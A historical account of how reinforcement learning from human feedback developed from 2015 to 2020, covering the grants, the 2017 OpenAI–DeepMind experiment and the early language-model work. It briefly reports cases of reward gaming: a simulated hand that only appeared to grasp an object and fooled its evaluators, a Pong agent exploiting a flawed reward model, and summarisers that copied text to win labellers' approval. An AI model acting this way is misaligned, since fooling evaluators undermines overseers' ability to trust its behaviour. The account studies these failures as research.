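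They then set out experiments in order of difficulty. An agent would first learn a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, while seeing its reward in only a random 10 percent of episodes. It would then learn Atari games, perhaps choosing when to see its score. The third step was a task with a more complicated reward, such as robot locomotion. If the agent could learn from few enough examples by then, a person could supply the rewards directly. This plan was much closer to the 2017 experiment, which used Atari games and simulated robots, than anything in Christiano's grant summary was.

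The paper also presented safety in a way that suited a laboratory. Amodei and colleagues wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines, and that discussing such scenarios could become needlessly speculative. They expected progress on semi-supervised reinforcement learning to be useful for reinforcement learning in general, whatever its effect on safety. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research site in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, writing that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and that safety concerns needed a basis in real machine learning research. Christiano's essays had mainly reached people who already worried about advanced AI. This paper, which came from Google and had a co-author at OpenAI, described research problems that could also interest readers who did not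 share that worry.

In the paper's acknowledgements, Christiano credited the Future of Life Institute's grant programme with supporting him and gave his grant number. He also said that he did a minority of his work on the paper as a contractor, for the nonprofit Theiss Research and at OpenAI. The acknowledgements are the most direct evidence that the 2015 grant helped bring the essays to the laboratories. They also show that Christiano was doing some work for OpenAI by the middle of 2016, before he had finished his doctorate.

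In their acknowledgements, Amodei and colleagues thanked several people who mattered later. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI the following year, and Shane Legg of DeepMind, who gave detailed feedback, became a co-author of the 2017 experiment. They also thanked Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy; Nick Beckstead, who had taken part in its decision to support the grants programme; and Daniel Dewey, who had helped the institute run the programme.

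*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, and Karnofsky (2016) disclosed in a blog post of the same title that four of them were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. He recommended the paper as a guide to the research that Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. Open Philanthropy had found its advisers among machine learning researchers, and they were now publishing the kind of agenda it wanted to fund. This does not show that Open Philanthropy commissioned the agenda, since Christiano had proposed the relevant part in his own essays and Google employed both lead authors.

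### From Google and Berkeley to OpenAI

Amodei left Google within weeks of the paper. He told Wiblin that he joined OpenAI around July 2016, and the Future of Life Institute (2016) described the move as recent when it introduced an interview with him at the end of August. A grant to an individual could not have provided what he said drew him there, which was a number of very talented researchers and a good place to think about safety alongside existing AI research.

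Christiano joined OpenAI more gradually, first as a contractor and only in 2017, the year he finished his doctorate, as a full-time researcher. Open Philanthropy was already describing him as an OpenAI researcher in March of that year. In July, Amodei said Christiano was probably one of the people who had done most to promote clear thinking about AI safety and connect it with current AI, and mentioned both his blog and the paper they had written together. It seems likely that the essays helped Christiano get the job, as well as supplying the idea he worked on there.

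Another of Amodei's projects at OpenAI was Universe, a software platform that connected agents to ordinary browser games through the pixels on the screen, which in principle gave them thousands of games to learn from. Amodei wanted to use it for safety research, for example by training an agent on one racing game and watching how it misbehaved in another. Universe did not work well, because the many copies of an agent had to run asynchronously, which was very hard to combine with machine learning. OpenAI scaled the project back and began work on a replacement. A laboratory with dozens of staff could afford to try again, whereas a lone researcher with a $50,000 grant could not have paid for the first attempt.

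### The $30 million grant and the board seat

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced that it would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI then had around 55 staff, so this came to about $180,000 a year per employee. The $30 million total was roughly 25 times what Open Philanthropy had added to the Future of Life Institute's programme, and 600 times Christiano's grant.

OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research in particular. Open Philanthropy instead proposed a partnership and general support, which OpenAI could spend as it chose. Under the partnership's terms, which Good Ventures also published, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and became responsible, with one other director, for overseeing its safety and governance work. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research "to the extent that there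 is promising work to be done", analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two organisations that best combined top researchers with an explicit aim of building transformative AI, meaning AI with very large effects on society. It believed that effective technical safety research would require such organisations, especially if industry continued to gain ground on universities. This reasoning differed from that behind the 2015 round, which had offered small sums to many academics. Open Philanthropy admitted that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, because keeping some breakthroughs secure might be important. It hoped that a seat on OpenAI's board would give it some influence over such questions.

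The timing of the announcement, three months before OpenAI and DeepMind published their experiment, is poor evidence that the grant caused the experiment. When the grant was announced, Amodei had been at OpenAI for about eight months. Christiano had been doing some work there since at least the previous summer, and the two had published an outline of suitable experiments in June 2016. OpenAI also had other large donors. Some of the grant may have helped pay for the last stage of the work, but general support cannot be traced to a particular project.

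OpenAI's existing safety research may have helped bring about the grant, since OpenAI could approach Open Philanthropy about such research because it already had people doing it. If the grant did influence RLHF, it more plausibly did so between 2017 and 2020, because the payments and Karnofsky's role on the board covered the time when OpenAI was applying the method to language models. Open Philanthropy planned to ask in later reviews, among other questions, whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did.

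Open Philanthropy disclosed at the end of the announcement that Amodei and Christiano were both its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Readers have reason to be cautious about Open Philanthropy's high opinion of OpenAI, since it relied on its technical advisers to judge which organisations mattered, and two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. It said it had also talked to other safety organisations and AI laboratories before making the grant.

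### How separate the two channels were

By mid-2017 the same few people had taken part in the grants programme, in the paper and in the laboratory.

| Person | 2015 grants programme | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 | OpenAI by mid-2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Gave about five sixths of the money | No part | Co-founder and a main donor |
| Dario Amodei | Reviewed proposals for Open Philanthropy | Joint lead author | Joined in July 2016, worked mainly on safety |
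| Paul Christiano | Received $50,000 | Co-author, partly on grant money | Contractor in 2016, then full-time researcher |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Received $88,050 for a summer programme | Co-author | No known post |
| Holden Karnofsky | Worked at Open Philanthropy, which added $1,186,000 | Thanked for discussions, recommended the paper | Board member |

The donors overlapped almost as much. Musk was the largest funder of the grants programme and a main donor to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy supported both, and its grant presumably explains why Amodei counted Dustin Moskovitz among OpenAI's main donors. Because donors were paying for OpenAI, its work on RLHF came from both philanthropy and a laboratory. Christiano, who had received a grant himself, also became a funder. In August 2017 he offered independent researchers about $120,000, more than twice the amount of his own grant. He stressed that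 the money had nothing to do with any organisation that employed him.

The 2015 grant supported one person's work on a question he had described in advance, and it was too small for him to hire colleagues. Open Philanthropy's general support let OpenAI's managers decide what to work on, and the published terms did not require them to spend any of it on learning from human feedback. Donors can take some credit for OpenAI having the staff and computers needed for an experiment on learning from human feedback, but Amodei, Christiano and their colleagues chose the experiment. Three of their four co-authors on the 2017 paper worked at DeepMind, which Google funded.

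## The 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind

University researchers had been training agents on human judgments for years before OpenAI and DeepMind ran their joint experiment. They had tried predicting a person's approval, asking for comparisons, showing short clips, and choosing which clips to ask about. But nobody had shown that these techniques worked with large neural networks on tasks where an agent needs thousands of hours of practice.

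### University work before 2017

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), from the University of Texas at Austin, introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A person watches the agent and presses one key to approve of what it does and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict these signals and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer had already considered an action's long-term effects, so the agent does not add up future rewards as an ordinary RL agent does. In this respect, TAMER is closer to Christiano's approval-directed agent than the 2017 system is.

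Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained agents on Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to get out.

On each task, at least a quarter of the trainers did not know how to program. By their third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines, while the other methods in Knox and Stone's comparison cleared five or fewer. Human feedback made the agents learn quickly, but they did not become especially good players. The best of the other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, though only after thousands of games.

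Live feedback also had a timing problem. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, faster than a person can react, so the program had to spread the credit for each key press over the actions of the previous 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Having people compare two recorded clips avoids this problem.

In France, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag asked experts for rankings instead of approval signals in *APRIL* (2012). They were interested in swarms of robots, where an expert can tell whether the swarm is doing well but can't write a reward for each robot or demonstrate what it should do. After each attempt, the expert says whether it was better than the best one so far. The algorithm uses the answers to estimate how much the expert values a trajectory, the record of everything the agent observed and did. It then looks for a new policy worth showing to the expert.

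Akrour and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car and on choosing 12 months of drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. On both, APRIL needed about 15 rankings to match a method that had started from an expert's demonstration. However, the rankings came from a simple rule rather than a human expert. In the cancer task, the rule ranked treatments by the total of tumour size and toxicity they left, with the lowest total ranked best.

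*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli at Oregon State University, used short clips instead of whole trajectories. They thought people would find clips easier to assess. Both clips in a pair started from the same situation. They assumed that the expert had an ideal policy in mind and would prefer the clip that matched it more closely. Their algorithm tracked a range of candidates for that policy and chose questions about situations where two candidates behaved differently. This took far fewer questions than picking pairs at random. They tested the method on four standard tasks, including riding a simulated bicycle, and here too a program gave all the answers.

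Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour's and that their way of asking for feedback closely followed Wilson's. They mostly added scale. Akrour's continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, while the 2017 robots had dozens. Akrour's algorithm valued a trajectory by a weighted sum of features, whereas the 2017 reward model for Atari worked from screen pixels. Christiano and colleagues described Akrour's features as hand-coded, which does not quite fit the 2012 version, where a clustering program built them from the agent's sensor readings.

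Short clips also saved time. The 2017 team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times as much human time. In the NeurIPS conference version, Christiano and colleagues added that nobody had tested Wilson's method with real human feedback. TAMER had used real people, but on tasks that an agent could learn orders of magnitude faster.

### Real people instead of simulated answers

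Christiano recalls that when he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered simulating the feedback for the experiment. A program that knew the true score would answer the questions, and the experiment would show that an agent could learn from a practical number of answers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had also proposed starting with simulated feedback. Amodei persuaded him that going straight to human feedback would be more compelling.

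Amodei was probably right about the audience. Researchers who thought human evaluation impractical had reason to doubt simulated answers, because real people get bored, misread clips and disagree with one another. Using human answers meant recruiting and instructing labellers, which was a modest amount of work for a laboratory. The team kept simulated answers for comparison, so that it could measure how much worse people were than a perfect judge.

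### The algorithm

In this experiment, the three steps of RLHF run at the same time instead of one after another. While the policy trains on the reward model's scores, a program cuts pairs of one- to two-second clips from the policy's behaviour and shows them to a person. The person chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". Meanwhile, the reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.

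The processes run asynchronously, so the reward keeps changing while the policy trains. The team therefore chose RL algorithms that cope well with a changing reward.

At the beginning, the clips showed an untrained policy moving at random. The team collected 500 comparisons at this stage for Atari, and a quarter of the total for the robots. After that, the number of comparisons people made for a given amount of practice fell by about half each time the total practice doubled. This gave the reward model a reasonable start and left some comparisons for behaviour that appeared later.

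The team also removed other clues about the goal. Atari games display the score on the screen, so the team covered the score with a black rectangle. A simulation of a walking robot normally stops when the robot falls, and an agent could learn from this alone that falling matters, so they let the simulation continue. They also removed the robot tasks' penalty for using too much force at the joints, because a person watching a clip can't see force.

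### From comparisons to rewards

A person judges a whole clip, but the policy needs a reward at every step. The reward model therefore gives each step a score, and adding up the scores gives the clip a total. Call the totals of two clips R₁ and R₂. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where exp(R) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power R. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

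Suppose the first clip's rewards add up to 2 and the second clip's to 1. Then exp(2) is 7.389 and exp(1) is 2.718, so

P = 7.389 / (7.389 + 2.718) = 0.731

The model predicts that the person will choose the first clip about 73 percent of the time.

People also make mistakes that have nothing to do with how close the clips are, such as pressing the wrong key. The algorithm therefore assumes a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, which would favour each clip half the time:

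0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708

In training, a number called the loss measures how wrong each prediction was. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person chooses the first clip, the loss is −ln(0.708) = 0.345. If the person chooses the second, which had a lower predicted probability, the loss is −ln(0.292) = 1.231. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, so its loss is the average of the two, 0.788. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over the comparisons. If the person chose the first clip, for instance, training can reduce the loss by raising the scores of the steps in that clip or lowering those in the other.

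The 10 percent allowance matters most when the model is confident. Suppose the totals are 10 and 0, and the person chooses the second clip by accident. The allowance reduces the loss from about 10 to about 3, so the network doesn't change a great deal to fit one mistake.

Only the difference between the totals affects the prediction. Totals of 102 and 101 give the same 0.731 as totals of 2 and 1, so the comparisons can't determine where zero is. The program therefore rescales the rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before the policy uses them. This step is routine, but a mistake in this kind of rescaling later delayed someone else by a couple of months.

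The team normally trained three reward models and averaged their scores, an arrangement known as an ensemble. Each model learned from its own random sample of the comparisons, so the three tended to disagree where they had little data. The program gathered ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Christiano and colleagues called this selection method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

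### Results on simulated robots

The team first tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks, including keeping a pendulum upright, swimming, and running on two or four legs. For each task, they measured an agent trained on 700 human comparisons against agents trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 simulated comparisons, and against an ordinary RL agent that received the true reward.

With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary RL on all eight tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, it did slightly better than RL with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it rewarded any behaviour that usually leads to success, as well as success itself.

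People were not much worse than the simulated judge. Depending on the task, a human comparison was between half as useful and just as useful as a simulated one. But on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, people did considerably better than the simulated judge. They had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which proved a useful intermediate goal. The original reward also included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

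Each human result comes from a single run, whereas the simulated and ordinary RL results are averages of five. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm judged six of the tasks, but one author judged the other two because time was short. The eight tasks together are good evidence that people can replace a simulated judge, though the evidence from any one task is weak.

### Results on seven Atari games

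The Atari games were harder, and the team used 5,500 human comparisons for each one. The contractors who made them first played the game for five minutes, since it is hard to tell from a short clip what a game is about. Their instructions were to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation.

| Game | What counted as good play | Result |
|---|---|---|
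| BeamRider | Shooting enemy ships without getting shot | Matched or came close to ordinary RL with 3,300 simulated comparisons |
| Pong | Getting the ball past the opponent | Matched or came close to ordinary RL with 3,300 simulated comparisons |
| Seaquest | Shooting fish and submarines, rescuing divers, not running out of air | Came near ordinary RL with simulated comparisons, but learned more slowly |
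| Qbert | Changing the colour of blocks without falling off | Came near ordinary RL with simulated comparisons; with human ones, never beat the first level |
| Space Invaders | Shooting enemy ships without getting shot | Never matched ordinary RL, but often passed the first level |
| Breakout | Breaking blocks and keeping the ball in play | Never matched ordinary RL; scored 20, or 50 with enough simulated comparisons |
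| Enduro | Overtaking other cars | Learned poorly from simulated comparisons; with human ones, beat ordinary RL |

On most games, human comparisons did as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues attributed the gap to mistakes, disagreements between contractors working on the same run, and uneven working hours, which left some stages of training with too many comparisons and others with too few.

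In Enduro and Qbert, much depended on what a person could see in a second or two. An Enduro agent that steers at random almost never overtakes anyone, so it gets hardly any reward from the game. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent more to learn from. In Qbert, however, short clips can be confusing, and the contractors may not have been able to tell which was better.

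The two laboratories' accounts differ a little on Breakout. Leike and colleagues wrote on DeepMind's website that the system "failed to work at all" on games like Qbert and Breakout. The paper's scores are for simulated comparisons, so both accounts may be true if the run with human comparisons went badly.

### Behaviours that no reward described

The team had checked the method against known rewards, but its purpose was to train behaviour for which nobody had written a reward. They tried three examples with the same settings as before. Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned the backflip from 900 comparisons, landing upright each time and then doing another. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, took 800 comparisons and under an hour to learn to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes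 in the background confused it.

For comparison, researchers at OpenAI spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand. Their formula combined the robot's backward rotation with its height and a few other terms. It worked, but they thought the resulting flip was much less elegant.

DeepMind's announcement gave the backflip as an example of what the system could learn from a person without technical expertise, but according to the paper, the authors themselves gave the feedback for all three new behaviours. A layperson could surely recognise a backflip, but the researchers did not test whether a layperson could teach it to the robot as efficiently as they did. Contractors gave feedback on tasks where the researchers already knew what good performance looked like and could write instructions accordingly.

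### What went wrong when feedback stopped, or misled

Using simulated comparisons, the team also removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. The most important finding was that collecting all the comparisons at the start of training could teach an agent the wrong behavior. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the ball went back and forth in the same pattern indefinitely.

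The reward model had learned only part of the goal. Its early comparisons used clips of the policy playing poorly, so it had to extrapolate to situations that arose only once the policy had improved. Where it overestimated the reward, the policy learned to seek out those situations. New comparisons would have corrected the error.

The team's other tests supported its decisions to show people clips and to ask for comparisons. The reward model learned considerably more from clips than from single frames, partly because people need a moment to work out what is happening even in a single frame. Comparisons worked much better than numerical scores on the robot tasks, where rewards vary greatly in size. Neither was consistently better in the Atari games, where the team had avoided the problem of varying size by reducing every reward to little more than its sign.

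Continuing feedback does not help if the person giving it is wrong. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved, and the reward model had predicted their judgments correctly, unlike in the Pong failure. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which they could do because they knew what had gone wrong. Christiano had worried in 2014 that an agent might find actions its overseer misunderstands, and this was a simple example.

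### What the experiment used

| Input | What the team had |
|---|---|
| RL algorithms | Two published methods, one for Atari and one for robots, with nearly all their usual settings |
| Test problems | An existing collection of Atari games and an existing physics simulator, both run through OpenAI's Gym software |
| Compute | For an Atari run, a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics chip, for about a day |
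| Labellers | Contractors, for between 30 minutes and five hours per experiment |
| Researchers | Three authors from OpenAI and three from DeepMind |
| Institutional support | Time, a place to work and encouragement for the collaboration |

Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. The 5,000 or so human comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. They argued that there was little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons much further, since computing already cost nearly as much as labelling.

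The runs with human feedback used 44,100 comparisons across all 15 tasks. At the contractors' usual three to five seconds each, that is 37 to 61 hours of work, or less than $450 at the minimum wage. The repeated runs with simulated answers needed more computing. If the team ran each of its five modified Atari versions three times on all seven games, those 105 runs would have cost about $2,600. Failed and exploratory runs would add to this, but nobody published how many there were. Even so, Christiano's $50,000 grant would probably have covered the computing and labelling behind the published results, though it would not have covered the team's salaries.

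Those people came from two safety teams, with some outside help. OpenAI's team included Tom Brown as well as Amodei and Christiano. Brown seems to have looked after the labelling, since contractors were instructed to message "@tom" if the clips ran out. He had moved to Google Brain by the time of the conference version. DeepMind had its own technical safety research team.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* thanks OpenAI and DeepMind for a supportive research environment and for encouraging the collaboration. It mentions no grant, although Christiano had credited the Future of Life Institute in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* a year earlier. The university researchers had depended on public money. Knox and Stone were funded by the US National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA, and Akrour's group by European and French programmes. None of these public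 funders was paying for AI safety, so learning from human judgments had support well outside Christiano's circle.

### An independent reproduction

An outsider should have been able to repeat the experiment if computing was cheap and the algorithm was public. Rahtz did so as a side project, which he described in *Lessons learned reproducing a deep reinforcement learning paper* (2018). He expected it to take three months, which he considered pessimistic, but it took about eight.

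Rahtz spent about $850 on cloud computing, some of it on 442 hours of graphics processor time, and also had free use of his university's cluster. The total horrified him, but it would cover only about 34 Atari runs at the price given in the original paper. A Pong agent that reliably beat the computer took up to ten hours to train. He also had to repeat runs, because RL results depend heavily on the random numbers used at the start. When he retested settings that had worked on his simplest problem, moving a dot to the centre of a square, they succeeded only one time in three. This is a reason for caution about the original paper's results from single runs with human feedback.

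Time was the larger burden. Getting the program to work on even a supposedly simple problem took four times as long as writing the first version. For a couple of months training failed, and nothing pointed to the cause because the reward model's predictions of people's choices looked accurate. Rahtz finally found that he had forgotten to rescale the images going into the reward model. Another time, training stopped working altogether after he corrected an obvious error in that model.

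Rahtz's experience suggests that skill was scarcer than computing power. He recommended John Schulman's code as a guide to the rescaling that had caused him so much trouble. Schulman, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was the lead author of the RL algorithm that the 2017 team used for its robots. Outsiders could read his code, but Christiano's team also had him as a colleague at OpenAI.

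The comparison is inexact because Rahtz worked in his spare time, and other commitments caused much of the delay. He also had a finished paper to follow and knew that the method could work, which the original team had to find out. A university group could probably have done the experiment in 2017 for a few thousand dollars in computing if it had people experienced in deep RL who were willing to spend months on the problem. OpenAI and DeepMind already had such people and let them choose the project.

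### Reactions at OpenAI

Amodei hoped that the paper would change minds within OpenAI as well as outside it. He told Wiblin in July 2017 that most of his colleagues thought safety worth considering, but that many doubted anyone could do useful work on it yet. He wanted to show them something concrete. Some said they now understood what he meant by safety work. Others saw ordinary machine learning and did not understand what it had to do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

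He accepted that the second group might be right, and that future systems could be so different that the method had no bearing on their safety. In that case, he would have done some useful machine learning and lost little. He also said that the method solved only part of one safety problem and still had to scale. To answer the doubters, he tried to write another paper explaining how he and Christiano thought this line of work would lead from video games to AGI.

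## Moving the method to language models, 2017 to 2020

Christiano planned to move from games and simulated robots to language models. He wanted RLHF working on text by the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. OpenAI published its first results on text in September 2019, but Christiano didn't think the method looked ready for a product until after a second paper a year later.

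The team wanted to work with text because a two-second video clip conveys very little of what people care about. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) argued in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people often express complicated values in words, and that defining the goal of a conversation requires the person taking part in it. The team's plans for amplification and debate also required AI systems that could discuss their work with an overseer. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values.

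### A weak prototype and the wait for better models

In mid-2017 Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher who went on to develop the GPT models, helped Christiano build a first version. Its language model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running summary. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up.

Christiano gives no further details, but the language model was probably the main problem. RLHF makes some of a model's outputs more likely than others, so it cannot do much to improve a model that writes only bad paragraphs. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that language models before GPT-1 had not trained on a wide range of writing. GPT-1, which Radford developed in 2018, used the transformer, a newer network design from Google. For GPT-2, Radford collected a larger and more varied body of text, while Amodei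 and other safety researchers trained larger and larger models, up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

In a later conversation with Chris Olah, Amodei said that the whole reason for scaling these models was that the existing ones were not smart enough for RLHF. Olah added that the safety team wanted to forecast AI progress so that people would take its concerns seriously. Both men had left OpenAI to found Anthropic by then, and had some reason to remember the scaling as safety work. Other people at OpenAI wanted larger models for other reasons. But if Amodei is even partly right, some of the people who wanted to use human feedback also pushed for the larger models it needed.

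### Irving's team

Irving arrived at about the time of the prototype and, by Christiano's account, was even more convinced than Christiano that language models were the most important place to study the method. The larger team that Irving started in 2018 had to build a lot of infrastructure for training and running large models, because GPT-2 was still in development and there was no finished system to build on. This work caused much of the delay.

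Wiblin and Harris's *PhD or programming?* (2018) is an interview with Daniel Ziegler, who had joined OpenAI's safety team as a research engineer about four months earlier. Ziegler said the team was applying the method of the 2017 experiment to natural language. It had about six people and expected a couple more soon. It had also just advertised for a general software engineer, with no machine learning experience required, because it had enough ordinary programming to do, such as building a website to collect human judgments and making experiments run faster.

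Ziegler had been in a doctoral programme at Stanford for two weeks when he went on leave. His earlier research was on proving that a file system would never lose data. To prepare for OpenAI's interview, he spent about six weeks reading some 50 papers on deep reinforcement learning and reimplementing a handful of them. A grant could have paid his salary elsewhere, but he wanted to join a team that already had a plan. He said that he had no research plan of his own that he thought would make a real difference, and that he could help with OpenAI's. Within about a year of the interview, he was joint first author of the team's first paper on text.

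### What changes when the output is text

In text generation, the prompt replaces the game state. Each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word, and the episode ends when the answer is complete. In 2017 the reward model scored every step of a clip. For text, it takes the prompt and the complete answer and gives a single score, because people can't judge a summary from its first few words.

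Because scoring text requires understanding it, the reward model, like the policy, starts as a copy of the language model, but with a new final layer that produces a score instead of predicting the next token. This helps explain why a few thousand comparisons can be enough. A model trained on millions of web pages can already distinguish cheerful writing from gloomy writing, so the comparisons mainly have to establish which kind people want.

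Starting from a good language model also creates a new danger, because training can destroy the good writing. Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy to produce happy text using only the score from an automatic classifier of product reviews. The policy learned to write strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the policy moved away from the original model:

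R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. The policy gives that answer with probability π(y|x), and the original model would have given it with probability ρ(y|x). The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the original model.

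Suppose the policy now gives each of two answers 2 percent of the time. One is sensible, and the original model gave it once in a thousand tries. The other is gibberish that the reward model scores too highly, and the original model gave it once in a billion.

| | Sensible answer | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score, r | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Ratio of new to original probability | 20 | 20,000,000 |
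| Natural logarithm of the ratio | 3.0 | 16.8 |
| Reward after the penalty, β = 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Reward after the penalty, β = 0.01 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

When β is 0.1, the sensible answer gets a higher reward after the penalty than the gibberish does, so training moves the policy towards the sensible answer. Lowering β to 0.01 makes the penalty too weak to prevent the gibberish from getting the higher reward.

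The best possible policy under this reward gives each answer a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) × exp(r/β), the original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the score. With β at 0.1, the gibberish's half-point lead multiplies its probability relative to the sensible answer by e⁵, or about 148. Since it started out a million times less likely, it remains very rare.

The penalty also keeps the policy's text similar to the samples people judged to train the reward model, where the model's scores are most reliable. In style tasks, people can reward cheerfulness without also having to judge coherence, because the penalty keeps the text coherent. Ziegler and colleagues took the idea from Natasha Jaques and her co-authors, who had used it to generate music and dialogue.

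A programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced nonsense, but the mistake also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model learned to write natural English that would get the lowest possible ratings. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop a training run, like the cord that workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull.

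### The 2019 experiments

Ziegler and colleagues used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They showed people four outputs at a time instead of two, because a labeller who has read a long prompt can judge two more answers with little extra effort. They had first asked for scores from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model changed. Christiano had described much the same problem in his essays.

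Two of the four tasks were about style. In both, the model continued a passage from a book by about a sentence. People chose the happiest continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. When the model was trained on 5,000 choices per task, people preferred it to the original 88 percent of the time for happiness and 86 percent for description. Training on 20,000 choices made no clear difference. People also preferred the model trained for happiness 77 percent of the time to one trained on the review classifier's scores, so their choices reflected something that was not in those scores.

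The other two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and summarising news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, with 60,000 choices for each. The table gives the share of articles or posts for which most labellers preferred the trained model's summary.

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| The original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
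| The human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The Reddit model's summaries beat human-written ones 96 percent of the time but lost to the first three sentences of the post, so they were probably not very good. The models mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit and 98 percent for news. Ziegler and colleagues called them "smart copiers" because they were selective about what they copied. For example, the Reddit model often started with the post's opening words, but almost never when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello".

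Copying did make the summaries more truthful. In a check of 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries made only claims that the source supported. For the model that imitated human summaries, the figures were 8 and 19, because it often swapped names or joined sentences in ways that made the summary false. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, so the policy may have learned to copy because that was the easiest way to be accurate.

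Labellers liked the copies much more than summaries written by people, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. Labellers and authors picked the same output out of four 38 to 46 percent of the time, depending on the task, compared with about 60 percent for two authors and 25 percent for random guessing. The reward model had learned what the labellers rewarded, and the problem was in their judgments, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object.

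The team's way of collecting data made this hard to notice. As in the 2017 experiment, it gathered new judgments throughout training. This seemed to help with summaries, since people preferred the resulting models about two thirds of the time over models trained only on judgments collected at the start. But a fault in any part stopped the whole system, and Scale AI, which supplied the labellers, had to return answers almost immediately. By the time it identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have been trained on that person's answers. The team decided to collect future judgments in large batches and check each batch before training again.

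### The 2020 summarisation project

Irving left for DeepMind in 2019, and Christiano took over the team, which became known as Reflection. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) returned to Reddit summaries with larger models and much closer supervision of the labellers. The researchers selected 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them about relationships, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens written by the poster. Their main models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and were built like GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. They trained each policy first to imitate the human summaries, and then against a reward model fitted to 64,832 comparisons between summaries.

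People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model about ten times its size, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43 percent. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better than the smaller one, partly because it wrote longer summaries. After adjusting for length, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that people preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 65 percent of the time. It also summarised news articles nearly as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although it had been trained to summarise only Reddit posts.

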